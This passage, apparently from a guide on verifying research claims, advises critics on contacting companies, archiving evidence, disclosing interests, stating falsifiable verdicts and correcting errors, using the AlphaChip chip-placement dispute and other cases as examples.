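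A checker should write to the people who made the claim and include the code and the exact items or logs behind the finding. Before writing, the checker should save dated copies of the public evidence in case the company changes it. Two weeks is usually enough for a company to check a calculation, though a new run may take longer.

The company can correct or dispute the finding, but it shouldn't be able to veto it. The checker should publish the company's reply with the finding, or report that there was none. A specific reply, such as "you used the wrong token limit", may require another run, but a general statement of confidence in the original result doesn't.

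#### Showing the work, and one's own interests

Critics should release at least as much as they ask of the company. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for circuit files from the 2023 study and did not get them. Cheng and colleagues have since published the data and scripts for their new study, and others have independently repeated its annealing results. Cheng and colleagues also found that part of their old setup was unrepeatable because one program gave a different output each time, and they fixed this by controlling the program's random seed.

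Critics have interests too. Kahng helped create RePlAce, one of the older methods that Google's paper claimed to beat, and readers should know that when they weigh his findings. Lawsen disclosed that Claude Opus wrote most of the comment on Apple's paper, in which Apple's researchers had tested another Claude model.

#### Saying what would change the verdict

A verdict is more useful if it names the evidence that would overturn it. For AlphaChip, it might read:

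On the public designs tested so far, AlphaChip does not consistently beat older methods. This finding would change if an outside group ran AlphaChip with Google's recommended settings on the same designs and got shorter wires and better timing than simulated annealing. Outsiders cannot check the results on Google's own chips unless Google releases those designs or lets an independent expert test them. There is no evidence of deliberate misreporting. Internal records showing that Google hid contrary results would be such evidence.

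This tells Google what it could do to answer the criticism, and it makes it harder for the critics to raise their demands later.

#### Correcting mistakes

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues reported that AlphaChip produced wires up to 10% shorter when it was given starting positions from another design tool. Google's authors disputed that this helped. The advantage disappeared in the new study, which used a different design and newer code, and Cheng and colleagues said that this differed from their earlier finding. Lawsen also handled the mistaken token calculation well, moving it to an appendix and explaining the error.

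Companies can also correct themselves quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts because of errors, less than 24 hours after posting them. A critic who finds a mistake in a published accusation should correct it just as quickly and send the correction to everyone who received the original.
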